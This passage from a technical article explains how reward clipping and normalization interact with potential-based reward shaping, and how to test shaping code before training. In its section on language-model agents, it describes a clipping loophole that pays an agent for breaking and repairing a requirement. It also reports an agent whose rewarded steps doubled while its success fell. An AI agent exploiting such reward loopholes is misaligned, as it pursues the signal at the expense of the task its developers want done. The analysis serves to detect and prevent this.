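This calculation can be stricter than necessary because it assumes that the largest task reward and the largest shaping reward could occur on the same step. In the block task, the agent receives the task reward only on the step that ends the episode, where the shaping term is −3. A designer who knows this can keep the limits at −1 and 1 and divide the potential by 3. The fall then gives exactly −1, pressing the button gives 1 − 1 = 0, and the loop is worth 0 again.

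If the goal's reward already equals the upper limit, shrinking a negative potential reduces the amount clipped, but no negative potential avoids clipping altogether. In the pit example with Φ = −distance/20, the last step of the walk gives 1 + 0.05 = 1.05, which clipping reduces to 1. This lowers the return of the walk by about 0.04, too little to change the choice between the goal and the pit.

On a step into a terminal state, the shaping term is −Φ(s), the full potential negated, even if the potential changes smoothly everywhere else. A designer who checks only ordinary steps could therefore miss that the limits clip every final reward.

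A low rate of clipping during training is weaker evidence than a bound on every reachable transition. In the loop, clipping affects only one step in six, but that step produces the loop's entire net gain in reward. An agent that has placed blocks but not yet toppled the tower or pressed the button would produce a log with no clipped rewards.

Clipping can occasionally be harmless even when it changes rewards. If it only lowers rewards and leaves every reward that an optimal policy receives unchanged, that policy remains optimal, because its return stays the same and no other policy's return rises. Checking this condition requires knowing the optimal policy. Raising a large negative reward is more dangerous, because it can give a poor policy a higher return than the best one.

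### Clipped progress rewards for language-model agents

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how much clipping changed rewards during real training. Its method, DARS, trains language models on multi-step tasks, such as household chores in the text-based simulator ALFWorld and purchases in the simulated store WebShop. Ordinary training rewards only the final result, so it gives no credit for useful steps in a failed attempt.

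DARS divides each task into requirements, some of which depend on others. For example, an agent has to find an object before picking it up. Another language model labels which requirements each step of an attempt fulfils, breaks or repairs. A fulfilled requirement counts fully towards the potential, or less if something it depends on is broken. The potential is the average over all requirements, so it lies between 0 and 1. The reward for a step is the change in potential, usually clipped to between −0.3 and 0.3.

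The clipping keeps these rewards comparable in size to the final reward when the learner normalizes them within a group of attempts. Without clipping or discounting, they would add up to the final potential. Chen and colleagues state that clipping, discounting and group normalization can break this equality, so they "do not claim policy invariance for the deployed signal."

Clipping can also let an agent gain reward by making a mistake and then fixing it. If three requirements in a chain are all fulfilled, the potential is 1. Breaking the first reduces the potential to 0.168, because the other two now count for only 0.368 and 0.135. Clipping turns this loss of 0.832 into a reward of −0.3. Repairing the error raises the potential to 0.667, and fulfilling the first requirement again raises it to 1. Both gains exceed 0.3, so each is clipped to 0.3. The agent ends where it began, with a net reward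 of 0.3. If it repaired the error and fulfilled the requirement in one step, it would receive 0.3 only once, for a net reward of zero.

Clipping also makes the total depend on how the agent divides up its progress, as two recorded shopping trips show. In the first, the agent found a suitable lamp, left the page, came back and bought it. The potential rose from 0 to 1, fell to 0.5 and returned to 1, giving clipped rewards of 0.3, −0.3 and 0.3. In the second, the agent opened a page for a cable, chose the size and then chose the colour, for clipped rewards of 0.3, 0.125 and 0.125. Both trips ended with a potential of 1, but the clipped rewards totalled 0.3 in the first and 0.55 in the second.

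Chen and colleagues examined 57,600 attempts from three ALFWorld training runs of 150 steps each, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each attempt, they compared the sum of the rewards with and without clipping.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts in which the agent broke and repaired a requirement | 1.2–1.5% |
| The same, among failed attempts only | 2.9–3.3% |
| Credit added by clipping, as a share of all positive credit | 1.1–1.4% |
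| Average effect of clipping on an attempt's total | −0.003 to −0.004 |
| Attempts that gained more than 0.05 from clipping | 0.8–1.0% |
| Attempts that lost more than 0.05 from clipping | 2.9–3.3% |

On average, clipping removed slightly more credit than it added. The share of attempts with a break and repair rose from 0.6–0.7% at the start of training to 1.6–2.3% in the middle, then fell to 1.0–1.6% at the end. The share of credit that clipping added stayed between 0.5% and 2.1%. In a separate comparison of recorded household, shopping and mathematics attempts, clipping affected 0.4% to 5.2% of steps.

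These figures are good evidence that the agents did not learn to exploit the loop in these runs, but they do not show that the loop was unprofitable. DARS gave step rewards only to failed attempts, so an agent that made and repaired an error before succeeding earned no extra reward. The agent also had at most 50 actions per attempt and needed the other model to record each break and repair. A longer run, or one that also rewarded steps in successful attempts, could give the agent more opportunity to discover the loop.

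Clipping can also do harm without creating a loop, and the totals don't measure that harm. In WebShop, opening a suitable product page often fulfils several requirements at once, and clipping discards most of that gain. With limits of ±0.3, the 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 63.0% of purchases correctly, against 67.7% without effective clipping. The same training method without DARS reached 65.9%, so DARS with clipping did worse than no DARS in this test. A second run with the ±0.3 limits reached 63.2%, which makes an unlucky run a less likely explanation. However, Chen and colleagues chose between the settings on the same tasks they used to report the scores.

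Removing one sign entirely did more damage. In an earlier ALFWorld experiment with a simpler potential, one agent received only rewards for progress. Its rewarded steps per attempt rose from 8.6 to 17.3 between the first and second halves of training, while its success rate fell from 17% to 14%. Another agent received only penalties, and its success rate stayed near 3%. An agent that received both avoided these failures. In small navigation tasks, Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a bonus that rewarded gains in potential and ignored losses, and none of their 20 runs learned the task. Chen and colleagues take their own result as a reason to keep both signs, but not as proof that an agent cannot exploit the clipped reward.

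## What normalization and scaling do to a shaped reward

Clipping changes only the rewards outside its limits, but normalization changes all of them, usually by subtracting an average, dividing by a measure of spread, or both. Programmers normalize because neural networks learn poorly from very large or very small numbers. Dividing every reward by the same fixed number doesn't harm shaping. However, subtracting an average can make the agent prefer short or long episodes, and a divisor that changes during an episode keeps the shaping rewards from cancelling completely.

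| Operation | Effect on the ranking of policies |
|---|---|
| Multiply R + F by a positive constant | none |
| Multiply only F by a constant | none |
| Multiply only R by a positive constant | none |
| Subtract a fixed mean from every reward | none in endless tasks, but depends on episode length in tasks that end |
| Divide R + F by a running estimate | can change while the estimate is moving |
| Normalize returns among attempts from the same state | none, and exact shaping has no effect at all |
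| Normalize single step rewards within a group | depends on episode length |

The table assumes that the shaping term itself is correct, with the learner's discount and a terminal potential of zero.

### Multiplying by a constant

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant k multiplies every return by k, so the ranking stays the same. Multiplying only the shaping term gives

k[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] = γ[kΦ(s′)] − kΦ(s),

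which is correct shaping with the potential kΦ. Multiplying only the task reward gives kR + F = k(R + F/k). This is the original task in other units, shaped with the potential Φ/k. A designer can therefore scale the task reward and the shaping term by different positive constants. The choice affects how strongly the shaping guides the agent early on, but not which policy is best.

Scaling the reward can still affect learning. Soft actor-critic, for example, adds a bonus for acting randomly, and that bonus matters less when the reward is larger. Scaling the task reward also changes the upper limit that Müller and Kudenko place on the potential. If Q-values start at zero, that limit is the goal's reward. Their lower limit is the reward for an ordinary step. If the task gives the same reward on every step, including the step into the goal, no potential lies between the two limits, and scaling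 the potential cannot make the first updates go in the right direction.

### Subtracting the mean

In a task that never ends, subtracting a mean μ from every reward is harmless because it is the same as shaping with a constant potential K = μ/(1 − γ), for which γK − K = −μ. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves an equivalent result: adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises the value of every state by c and leaves the advantages of actions unchanged.

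In a task that ends, the terminal potential has to be zero, so correct shaping would charge the whole of K on the last step. Plain subtraction charges only μ. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted charge is

μ(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ),

which grows with n. A positive mean gives the agent an incentive to rush, and a negative mean gives it an incentive to wait. Müller and Kudenko point out that an earlier analysis of constant reward shifts, by Sun and colleagues, left out the condition on terminal states.

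In the pit example, the agent starts 20 steps from a goal worth 1, beside a pit worth 0, with γ = 0.99. Without shaping, an agent that always reaches the goal averages a reward of 0.05 per step. If that average is subtracted from each reward, walking to the goal has a discounted return of −0.08 and entering the pit has a return of −0.05, so the agent narrowly prefers the pit.

With correct shaping and Φ = −distance, the walk was worth 20.83 and the pit 20. The shaped rewards on the walk add up to 22.9 before discounting, a mean of 1.145 per step. Subtracting this mean from every reward makes the walk worth −0.02 and the pit 18.86. The shaping was harmless before the subtraction, but it raised the mean, so subtracting the mean penalizes the agent heavily for each step it stays alive.

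Re-estimating the mean makes the problem worse here. Once the agent always jumps into the pit, every episode consists of a single reward of 20, so the mean rises to 20. Subtracting that mean makes the pit worth 0 and the walk worth −343.

If the task reward is −1 on every step, its mean is also −1, so subtracting the mean turns every reward into 0 and the agent no longer has a reason to finish quickly.

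Subtracting a constant is safe if the agent can't influence the number of rewards it collects. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that standardized returns stay the same when every reward in a training epoch is multiplied by one positive constant and shifted by another. In the proof, every return sums the same number of rewards, so the shift changes all returns by the same amount. The proof would not cover a task that the agent can end early.

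### Dividing by a running estimate

Many programs divide each reward by a running estimate of spread, σ, which they update as new rewards arrive. Let σₜ be the divisor on step t. The shaping terms of an n-step episode then contribute

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)]/σₜ, for t from 0 to n − 1.

The potential of a state appears twice in this sum. The agent receives γᵗΦ(sₜ)/σₜ₋₁ for arriving in sₜ and pays γᵗΦ(sₜ)/σₜ for leaving it. If the episode ends in a state with potential zero, the total is

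−Φ(s₀)/σ₀ + Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ)(1/σₜ₋₁ − 1/σₜ), for t from 1 to n − 1.

If σ is constant, the sum is zero. If σ rises and the potentials are positive, the agent loses less reward on leaving a state than it gained on entering it, so it gets extra reward for being in high-potential states while σ rises. If σ falls, being in those states reduces its reward. Negative potentials reverse both effects.

Suppose the potentials lie between 0 and Φ_max and σ only rises during the episode. The leftover is then at most

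Φ_max(1/σ₀ − 1/σₙ₋₁).

This limit depends on how far σ moves, not on γ or directly on the length of the episode. An estimate of σ that averages over all past training moves less as training goes on, because each new episode is a smaller share of the data. The table gives the limit for a 200-step episode with potentials up to 5. The leftover is multiplied by σ₀ to put it in the units of the original reward.

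| Steps before the episode | Returns in the episode | Rise in σ | Largest leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | twice the usual variance | 8% | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | twice the usual variance | 0.01% | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 100 times the usual variance | 71% | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 times the usual variance | 1% | 0.05 |

Compared with a goal reward of 1, the leftover is negligible late in training but not in the first few thousand steps. It can also become large again when the agent discovers a part of the task with much bigger rewards. Gymnasium's documentation warns of much the same problem, saying that its reward-normalizing wrapper will scale rewards incorrectly if the wrapper is new or the policy has changed recently. Resuming training with a new wrapper, without loading the saved statistics, recreates the conditions of early training.

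An estimate of σ with a short memory is riskier because it can rise and fall repeatedly. Take the agent that stacks five blocks, reaches a potential of 3 and knocks the tower over. Suppose σ is 1 while it stacks, jumps to 1.5 on the fall because the negative reward is so large, and then returns to 1. After scaling, the gains add 2.85 and the fall subtracts 1.90, so each pass yields 0.95 from shaping that should sum to zero. If σ is estimated over all of training, the agent cannot repeat this for long, because one more fall hardly changes σ.

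A changing divisor also gives early and late task rewards different weights. This happens even without shaping, and correcting the shaping term does not prevent it.

### Potentials that change over time

Dividing by σ amounts to using the potential Φ/σ, which changes during training even if Φ is fixed. Shaping can tolerate a changing potential, but only if the program pairs the old and new values correctly. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives when the shaping term is

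F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. On leaving a state, the program must subtract the potential that the state had on arrival. The terms then cancel as before and leave −Φ(s₀, t₀).

Suppose a neural network supplies the potential. It assigns 4 to a state when the agent arrives, and a training update raises that to 6 before the agent leaves. Code that recomputes both potentials on every step subtracts 6 when the agent leaves, even though the agent earned only 4 for arriving. Correct code stores the 4 and subtracts it instead.

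For a running divisor, the matching term on step t is

γΦ(sₜ₊₁)/σₜ − Φ(sₜ)/σₜ₋₁.

Ordinary normalization divides both potentials by σₜ. A program with access to σ can instead store the scaled potential from the previous step, Φ(sₜ)/σₜ₋₁, and subtract that. The two versions differ by Φ(sₜ)(1/σₜ₋₁ − 1/σₜ), which is the leftover in the running-normalization formula, so storing the scaled potential avoids it.

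Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated their result with random potentials that never converged. Before their proof, some researchers believed that the agent could not converge until the potential did. They also proved that shaping with a changing potential is no longer equivalent to setting the learner's initial Q-values, because those values are set before the later changes are known.

The 2012 theorem covers rewards in the order the agent received them, so applying it to learners that reuse stored transitions takes more care. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on this theorem while it keeps improving its potential throughout training. According to Bahrpeyma, the method also recomputes the shaped rewards of stored transitions, and the published description does not make clear how. If it refreshes only Φ(s′) and keeps the old Φ(s), the terms no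 longer cancel. If it refreshes both, every transition uses the same potential until the next recomputation, and the original 1999 theorem applies to that potential. The critic still has to track a target that shifts at each recomputation, and neither theorem covers how well it will do so.

If a learner stores raw rewards and normalizes each training batch by dividing it by the current σ, all the shaping terms in that batch share one divisor and can cancel. If it stores already normalized rewards, the batch mixes divisors from different stages of training, which can prevent the terms from cancelling.

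### How Stable-Baselines3 normalizes rewards

Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of reinforcement learning algorithms, offers a wrapper called `VecNormalize`. On each training step its code does the following:

- It multiplies a running return by the wrapper's own `gamma` and adds the new reward. Each parallel copy of the environment has its own running return.
- It updates one shared variance estimate with these returns.
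- It divides the new reward by the square root of that variance, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
- It clips the result to between −10 and 10.
- It resets the running return to zero if the episode has ended.

The code subtracts the mean from observations but not from rewards, so it adds no penalty per step. The lagom library also leaves the mean in rewards, and its documentation warns that subtracting it could degrade performance.

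`VecNormalize` updates the variance before dividing, so an unusually large reward increases its own divisor. σ changes by design. A developer's comment in Stable-Baselines3's *Assert that the VecNormalize wrapper handles the new truncations correctly* (2022) explains that the scaling is meant to avoid large values and to evolve with the agent's performance. Setting `training=False` stops the updates and keeps σ constant.

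**The discount setting.** The wrapper's `gamma` is 0.99 unless the user changes it, whatever discount the learner uses. A mismatch between the two changes only σ. It does not create the residual reward (γ_s − γ)Φ(s′) that a mismatch between shaping and learner does, because the wrapper never multiplies a potential by its `gamma`. For independent rewards of equal variance, the spread of the returns is proportional to 1/√(1 − γ²), so if the learner uses 0.999 and the wrapper 0.99, the scaled returns have about three times the intended spread. Once σ has settled, this factor is constant and harmless.

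Each scaled reward is clipped separately, although a code comment describes the clipping limit as applying to the "discounted reward". In the original units, the limits are −10σ and 10σ. Even when this range seems wide, it can clip the last shaping term.

Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps. The agent spends 989 of them at potential 0, climbs to potential 5 in ten steps of 0.5, and ends the episode on the last step. The task reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Because the running return is zero for most of the episode, σ is only about 0.29, and the clipping limits are about −2.9 and 2.9. Clipping doesn't change the rewards for the climb. The last reward should be −4 for success and −5 for failure, but clipping turns both into about −2.9. The learner therefore gets the same reward for success and failure, even though σ has stabilized and the shaping discount is correct.

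The shaping also contributes to σ. A larger potential usually increases the spread of the returns, which makes the task reward smaller after normalization. This rescaling alone doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it can make a small task reward harder for a neural network to learn.

### Two recent claims about normalized shaping

Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task reward and the shaping term separately and, where appropriate, normalizing them separately. He calls this "an implementation choice rather than a condition for policy invariance." That is correct for constant scales, because multiplying each term by any positive constant preserves the ranking of policies. It is not correct for a running divisor on the shaping term, which leaves the same kind of leftover as dividing the combined reward, or for subtracting a mean, which gives the agent an incentive to shorten or lengthen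 episodes.

Bahrpeyma also warns that normalizing the combined reward can change the relative scale of its two parts. This can happen only between steps, because on any single step both parts are divided by the same σ. If σ doubles between an early shaping reward and a later task reward, the task reward has half the relative weight it would have had under a constant σ.

The other claim concerns the rule that correct shaping leaves the temporal-difference error unchanged once the critic has learned V − Φ. Khabibullaev and Dandekar state that this identity is only approximate when `VecNormalize` scales the rewards. To see how far off it is, suppose the critic has learned (V − Φ)/σ_c, where σ_c is the scale of the rewards it learned from. If the current divisor is σₜ, the error becomes

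δ/σ_c + (r + F)(1/σₜ − 1/σ_c),

where δ is the unshaped error. When σₜ equals σ_c, the second part is zero and the identity is exact apart from a constant factor. PPO programs usually standardize their advantage estimates, which removes that factor too. The claim is therefore right for a moving σ but too pessimistic for a constant one, provided clipping never takes effect.

Shaping contributes F(1/σₜ − 1/σ_c) to the discrepancy. If σ has risen from 1 to 1.05 since the critic last adjusted to it, an ordinary shaping reward of 0.05 changes the discrepancy by −0.002. A final shaping reward of −5 changes it by +0.24, which makes ending the episode look better than it is. This can happen even if σ stays constant within each episode, because the critic takes time to adjust to a new scale.

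### Comparing attempts within a group

Language-model training often does without a critic. Methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) have the model attempt the same task several times, then subtract the group's mean return from each attempt's return and divide the difference by the group's standard deviation. GiGPO, which Chen and colleagues build on, also compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts, using the return from that point onwards.

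Exact shaping has no effect when returns from the same state are compared by subtracting their mean, whether or not the result is divided by their standard deviation. Shaping adds −Φ(s) to every return from state s, and subtracting the mean removes that amount. If three returns are 1, 0 and 1 and the potential is 3, the shaped returns are −2, −3 and −2. The differences from the mean and the standard deviation are unchanged. To gain from progress rewards here, a method has to break this cancellation. Chen and colleagues, for example, keep the potential at the end of a failed attempt instead of setting it to zero, so an attempt that got further receives more credit.

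*PhysEDA* (2026), a chip-design method, makes a similar point about policy-gradient training. Every attempt starts from an empty layout, so Φ(s₀) is a constant, and the baseline (the reference value subtracted from returns) cancels it. The proof also leaves a term that depends on the final layout. This term favours some layouts over others unless all final layouts have the same potential, for example zero.

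Shaping can still matter if the program compares returns from different states. Subtracting Φ(s) then gives each state its own baseline. Suppose the usual return is 0.9 from one state and 0.3 from another. If the potential is close to these values, the shaped returns are both near zero, and the remaining differences depend more on the actions. *PhysEDA* notes that a potential correlated with the return reduces the variance of the policy update, while an unrelated one increases it.

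Normalizing individual step rewards does more damage. Suppose the program subtracts the mean step reward μ of the whole group from every step, divides by the standard deviation σ, and then adds up each attempt's rewards. An attempt with n steps and a raw total of G scores

(G − nμ)/σ.

The program charges μ for every step, or pays for every step if μ is negative.

This example uses a group of four attempts, with no discounting and a reward of 1 for success. Exact shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from each attempt's total reward. The table lists the scores before division by σ.

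| Attempt | Normalized by return | By step, Φ(s₀) = 0 | By step, Φ(s₀) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in 5 steps (two attempts) | 0.25 | 0.53 | −0.22 |
| Success in 20 steps | 0.25 | −0.88 | 2.13 |
| Failure after 2 steps | −0.75 | −0.19 | −1.69 |

When the program normalizes whole returns, all three successes score the same, whatever the potential. When it normalizes step rewards and the starting potential is 0, giving up after two steps scores better than succeeding in 20. With a starting potential of 2, the mean step reward is negative, and the slow success scores far above the quick ones. The starting state's potential, which is irrelevant under exact shaping, therefore determines whether the model learns to finish quickly or take extra steps.

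Dividing step rewards by a common scale without subtracting their mean avoids penalizing steps without progress, which still score zero. Chen and colleagues do this in one version of their method.

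## Placing the shaping term and testing it before training

Clipping, mean subtraction and division by a changing value break reward shaping when a program applies them to the sum of the task reward and the shaping term. The safe order is to process the task reward first, then add the shaping term inside the learner with the learner's own γ, and make no further changes to the sum. A few quick tests on recorded paths can show whether a program does this before training starts.

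### The order of operations

For a learner that reuses stored transitions, the core of the code is short:

```
# while acting
buffer.add(s, a, raw_reward, s_next, terminated)

# while learning, for each sampled transition
r = process(raw_reward)            # clip or scale the task reward only
g = 0 if terminated else gamma     # the learner's own variable
F = g * phi(s_next) - phi(s)       # both potentials from the same phi
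target = r + F + g * next_value    # nothing alters r + F
```

The variable `g` multiplies both the next potential and the next value, so they keep the same discount when someone tunes γ. Setting `g` to 0 on a step into a terminal state also makes the terminal potential count as zero. At a time limit, `terminated` is false, and `s_next` must be the last state of the old episode. Programs that reset the environment automatically often return the first state of the new episode instead.

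The reward has to stay untouched, but clipping the temporal-difference errors is much safer for shaping. DQN clipped both, according to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. Once the critic has learned V − Φ, the shaped and unshaped errors are equal, so clipping them has the same effect on both learners.

When a library makes it hard to change the learner's code, the next best place for shaping is a wrapper outside all the wrappers that clip or normalize rewards, so that it acts last. It should read γ from the learner, and the programmer has to check that the learner does not process the rewards again.

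With this order, the guarantee applies to the processed task reward. If the program clips the task reward, correct shaping preserves the ranking of policies in the clipped task, including any bad preferences that clipping introduced. Whoever chooses the processing still has to evaluate the agent on the raw score.

The potential should also be on the same scale as the processed rewards. If a goal is worth 100 points and the program divides task rewards by 20, the learner receives 5 for reaching it. A potential that rises to 100 would overestimate the value by a factor of 20. The ranking of policies would stay the same, but early learning could be worse.

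### What to store for replay

The buffer should store the raw task reward, both states and the termination flag rather than the shaped reward, so that the program can recompute the shaped reward when γ, Φ or the reward scale changes. If actions last different numbers of steps, the buffer also needs the duration k. A learner that uses n-step returns can compute the whole shaping contribution from the first and last states, as γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), or −Φ(s₀) if the episode ends within those n steps.

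If the potential changes during training, the critic's target changes too, whether the shaping reward uses stored or recomputed potentials. Storing the two potentials from the time of the transition reproduces the original shaping reward, but, as Bahrpeyma points out, a sampled batch then mixes potentials from many stages of training. Recomputing both at each update, as the code above does, gives a correctly shaped task that changes with each revision of Φ.

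Bahrpeyma suggests revising the potential only at fixed intervals and emptying the buffer each time, although this discards data. He found no controlled study of which choice works best. A fixed potential requires no such choice, and storing Φ(s) and Φ(s′) only saves computation.

### Keeping the potential small

A designer who cannot move the shaping term can limit the range of Φ so that the existing pipeline does little harm. For example, if the program clips rewards to between −1 and 1 and the task reward ranges from 0 to 1 on an ordinary step, a positive potential can push the total above the upper limit. Halving the task reward and keeping potentials between 0 and 0.5 keeps the total between −0.5 and 0.995 at γ = 0.99, so clipping never changes it.

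Halving both the task reward and the potential does not help with a missing γ, because that error matters in proportion to the size of the potential relative to the task reward, and the ratio stays the same. Shrinking Φ alone is the only rescaling that helps, but it also weakens the hint.

Very small rewards can also hurt learning. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent trained with the actor-critic algorithm A2C on Catch, a small game, scored 0.993 with ordinary rewards but only 0.008 when all rewards were multiplied by 0.001. Most designers would not scale rewards down this far, and the experiment scaled the task reward too, but the result is a reason not to shrink all rewards just to avoid clipping.

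### Rescaling value targets with PopArt

PopArt, the method introduced in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, deals with very large numbers inside the critic and leaves the reward alone. The network produces a normalized value n(s), and the program converts it to ordinary units as V(s) = σn(s) + μ. For each update it does the following:

- It computes the target, r + F + γV(s′), in ordinary units.
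- It updates μ and σ, the running mean and spread of the targets.
- It rescales the network's last layer so that V(s) stays the same for every state.
- It trains n(s) towards (target − μ)/σ.

The third step preserves the critic's value estimates when μ and σ change. If μ = 0, σ = 1 and the network outputs 2, the value is 2. When μ changes to 1 and σ to 4, the program adjusts the last layer so that the output becomes 0.25, and the value is still 4 × 0.25 + 1 = 2. In general, it multiplies the last layer's weights by σ/σ_new and replaces its bias b with (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new.

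Unlike subtracting a mean from rewards, subtracting μ here does not create an incentive to shorten or lengthen episodes. The program adds μ back before it uses the next state's value, so μ is not deducted at each step. The shaping terms are also combined in unnormalized units, so they telescope.

PopArt also limits the size of the normalized targets without clipping them. If each new target has weight β in the running statistics, no normalized target can exceed √((1 − β)/β) in absolute value, which is about 100 for β = 0.0001. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) used β = 0.0003, which gives a limit of about 58, and β did not need tuning. The paper also kept σ between 0.0001 and a million to avoid numerical problems.

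The cost is a change to the critic's last layer and its update code, which is more work than switching on a reward wrapper. On Atari games, PopArt replaced reward clipping without lowering overall performance. The Catch experiment, with 12 random seeds per setting, shows a limit:

| Reward multiplied by | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

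PopArt fixed the agent's problems with huge rewards but not with tiny ones. It also cannot correct a wrong shaping discount, because it preserves any error in F.

### Starting the value function at Φ

A learner with a table of Q-values can do without a shaping term altogether. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a shaped learner whose table starts at Q₀(s, a) with an unshaped one whose table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Let ΔQ be the total change in an entry so far, and suppose it is the same in both tables. On the next experience the unshaped learner's error is

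r + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + ΔQ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − ΔQ(s, a).

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it comes out of the maximum as γΦ(s′). The resulting error equals the shaped learner's error, which has γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) added to the reward. Both tables therefore change by the same amount again, and by induction they do so at every update. Starting from Q₀ = 0 with γ = 0.9, a step that moves from potential 0.5 to potential 0.8 and earns no task reward gives an error of 0.22 in both learners.

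The result also holds for Sarsa, an algorithm similar to Q-learning, and for versions of both algorithms that use eligibility traces, which spread each error over earlier steps. The two learners also choose actions the same way under greedy, ε-greedy and softmax selection.

Initializing the values with the potential avoids a second copy of γ and leaves no shaping term for reward processing to distort. The entries for terminal states must still be zero. The potential must also be fixed, because the program uses it only once. Wiewiora warns that a learner whose starting values are too low may need time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal, so a poor potential can greatly slow learning with this method too.

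A neural network has no table to fill in. Training it to output Φ beforehand is only a rough substitute, because later updates for one state change the values of others, and Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the equivalence for such learners. Adding Φ to the network's output as a fixed offset works better. If the critic's value is n(s) + Φ(s), where n(s) is the network's output, its error on a non-terminal step is

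r + γ[n(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [n(s) + Φ(s)] = r + F + γn(s′) − n(s).

This error equals that of a network trained on the shaped reward, so the updates are the same. Only the task reward passes through the reward pipeline. Like the recommended order, the offset requires access to the critic's code. Methods without a critic cannot use it.

### Summing the shaping along recorded paths

Looking for these errors by training an agent and watching it takes a lot of compute and gives ambiguous results. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that training can fail even with a correct reward, and that a wrong reward can still produce the desired behaviour in the test environment.

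A programmer can check the shaping term in seconds by summing it along a recorded path. The programmer runs the path through the reward pipeline, reads the rewards at the last point before the learner's update, and adds them up, discounted with the learner's γ. The sum should equal the telescoped value, which is −Φ(s₀) if the episode terminated and γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) if it did not. Paths without task reward are easiest to check because all the reward comes from shaping.

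With γ = 0.9, the discounted shaping terms should sum to 0 along a path through states with potentials 0, 0.5 and 0.8 to a terminal state with potential 0.

| Code | Three shaping rewards | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.45, 0.22, −0.8 | 0 |
| γ omitted | 0.5, 0.3, −0.8 | 0.122 |
| Correct formula, then clipping at −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.45, 0.22, −0.5 | 0.243 |

The errors are in units of reward, so they can be compared directly with differences in return between paths. Omitting γ makes this path's return look 0.122 too high, enough to rank it above an error-free path whose true return is 0.1 higher.

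The sum must be discounted. Otherwise, the code that omits γ gives 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 0 and passes, while the correct code gives −0.13 and fails. For terminated episodes, the expected value must be −Φ(s₀), even if the code returns a nonzero potential for the final state. If the code leaves the goal's potential at 1, the sum in the example is 0.729. A test that gets Φ(sₙ) from the same code would also expect 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729 and miss the error.

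When γ is close to 1, the error can be smaller than the test's tolerance. Omitting γ on the same path at γ = 0.999 produces an error of 0.0013. Setting the learner's γ to 0.5 for the test raises the error to 0.45. This change also exposes a hard-coded shaping discount, which would otherwise pass whenever it matched the learner's γ.

The test can miss errors on transitions that are not in the recorded paths. For example, a random policy may never reach the high potentials where clipping starts, so the recordings should include a success, a failure, an episode cut off by the time limit, a loop and the largest drop in potential the programmer can arrange. If the pipeline includes a running normalizer, it has to keep running during the test, because freezing its divisor σ hides the error that a changing σ leaves in the sum. A constant positive σ is harmless, but it changes the correct test result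 to −Φ(s₀)/σ.

### Shifting the potential by a constant

Adding a constant c to the potential should lower the return of every terminated episode from the same start by c. The programmer can check this using whole returns, without separating the shaping from the task reward or knowing Φ(s₀).

This comparison uses the path above and an episode that goes from the same start to a failure state in one step. Neither contains task reward. The programmer adds 1 to every number the potential function returns, and correct code then resets terminal potentials to zero. The faulty versions marked "not reset" instead use the function's terminal potentials, which were originally 1 for the goal and 0 for the failure state.

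| Code | Difference before | Difference after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 |
| γ omitted | 0.122 | 0.312 |
| Clipping at −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.243 | 0.553 |
| Terminal potentials not reset | 0.729 | 0.558 |
| γ omitted and terminal potentials not reset | 0.932 | 0.932 |

The test misses the case in the last row. When both mistakes are present, the constant cancels on every step, including the final one, so the difference does not change. The path-sum test catches this case because the sum is 0.932 instead of 0.

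The two episodes must also have different lengths, because with γ omitted, the constant changes every n-step return by the same amount, −cγⁿ⁻¹, so episodes of equal length would not reveal the error. The comparison should exclude episodes cut off by a time limit unless the programmer adds the learner's estimate of the remaining value. A large constant may also trigger clipping that the real potential would not. The resulting failure would be a false alarm for the current potential, but it is useful to know about if someone plans to shift that potential later.

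### Solving a small version exactly

Path tests show that returns have shifted, but not whether the best policy has changed. To check the policy, a programmer can build a version of the task with perhaps a few hundred states and compute its Q-values by value iteration, which repeatedly replaces each Q-value with the expected reward plus γ times the best next value. At γ = 0.99, shrinking the initial error by a factor of a million takes about 1,400 sweeps through the table, which run quickly at this size.

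The program solves the task with and without shaping, passing both rewards through the real processing code. It then compares the best actions in every state, allowing for ties. It should also check that Q′(s, a) + Φ(s) equals Q(s, a) for every non-terminal state and action, because a fault can change the Q-values without changing the best actions.

Suppose an agent is next to a goal worth 1, its current state has a potential of 0.5, and γ is 0.99 but is missing from the shaping code. Entering the goal has a shaped Q-value of 0.5, and standing still for one step has 0.495. Entering is still best, so the comparison of policies passes. Adding back the potential gives 1 and 0.995, but the original values are 1 and 0.99. The 0.005 difference reveals the missing γ before a large enough potential makes the error change the agent's behaviour.

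A test task can be too small to reveal a shaping error. In the earlier pit example, an agent 14 steps from the goal still walked to it despite the missing γ, while an agent 15 steps away jumped into the pit. A ten-step corridor would have shown no change of policy. The small version therefore needs the full task's range of potentials and, if possible, its longest routes. Value iteration assumes that each transition has one fixed reward, so it can represent clipping but not a divisor that changes during training.

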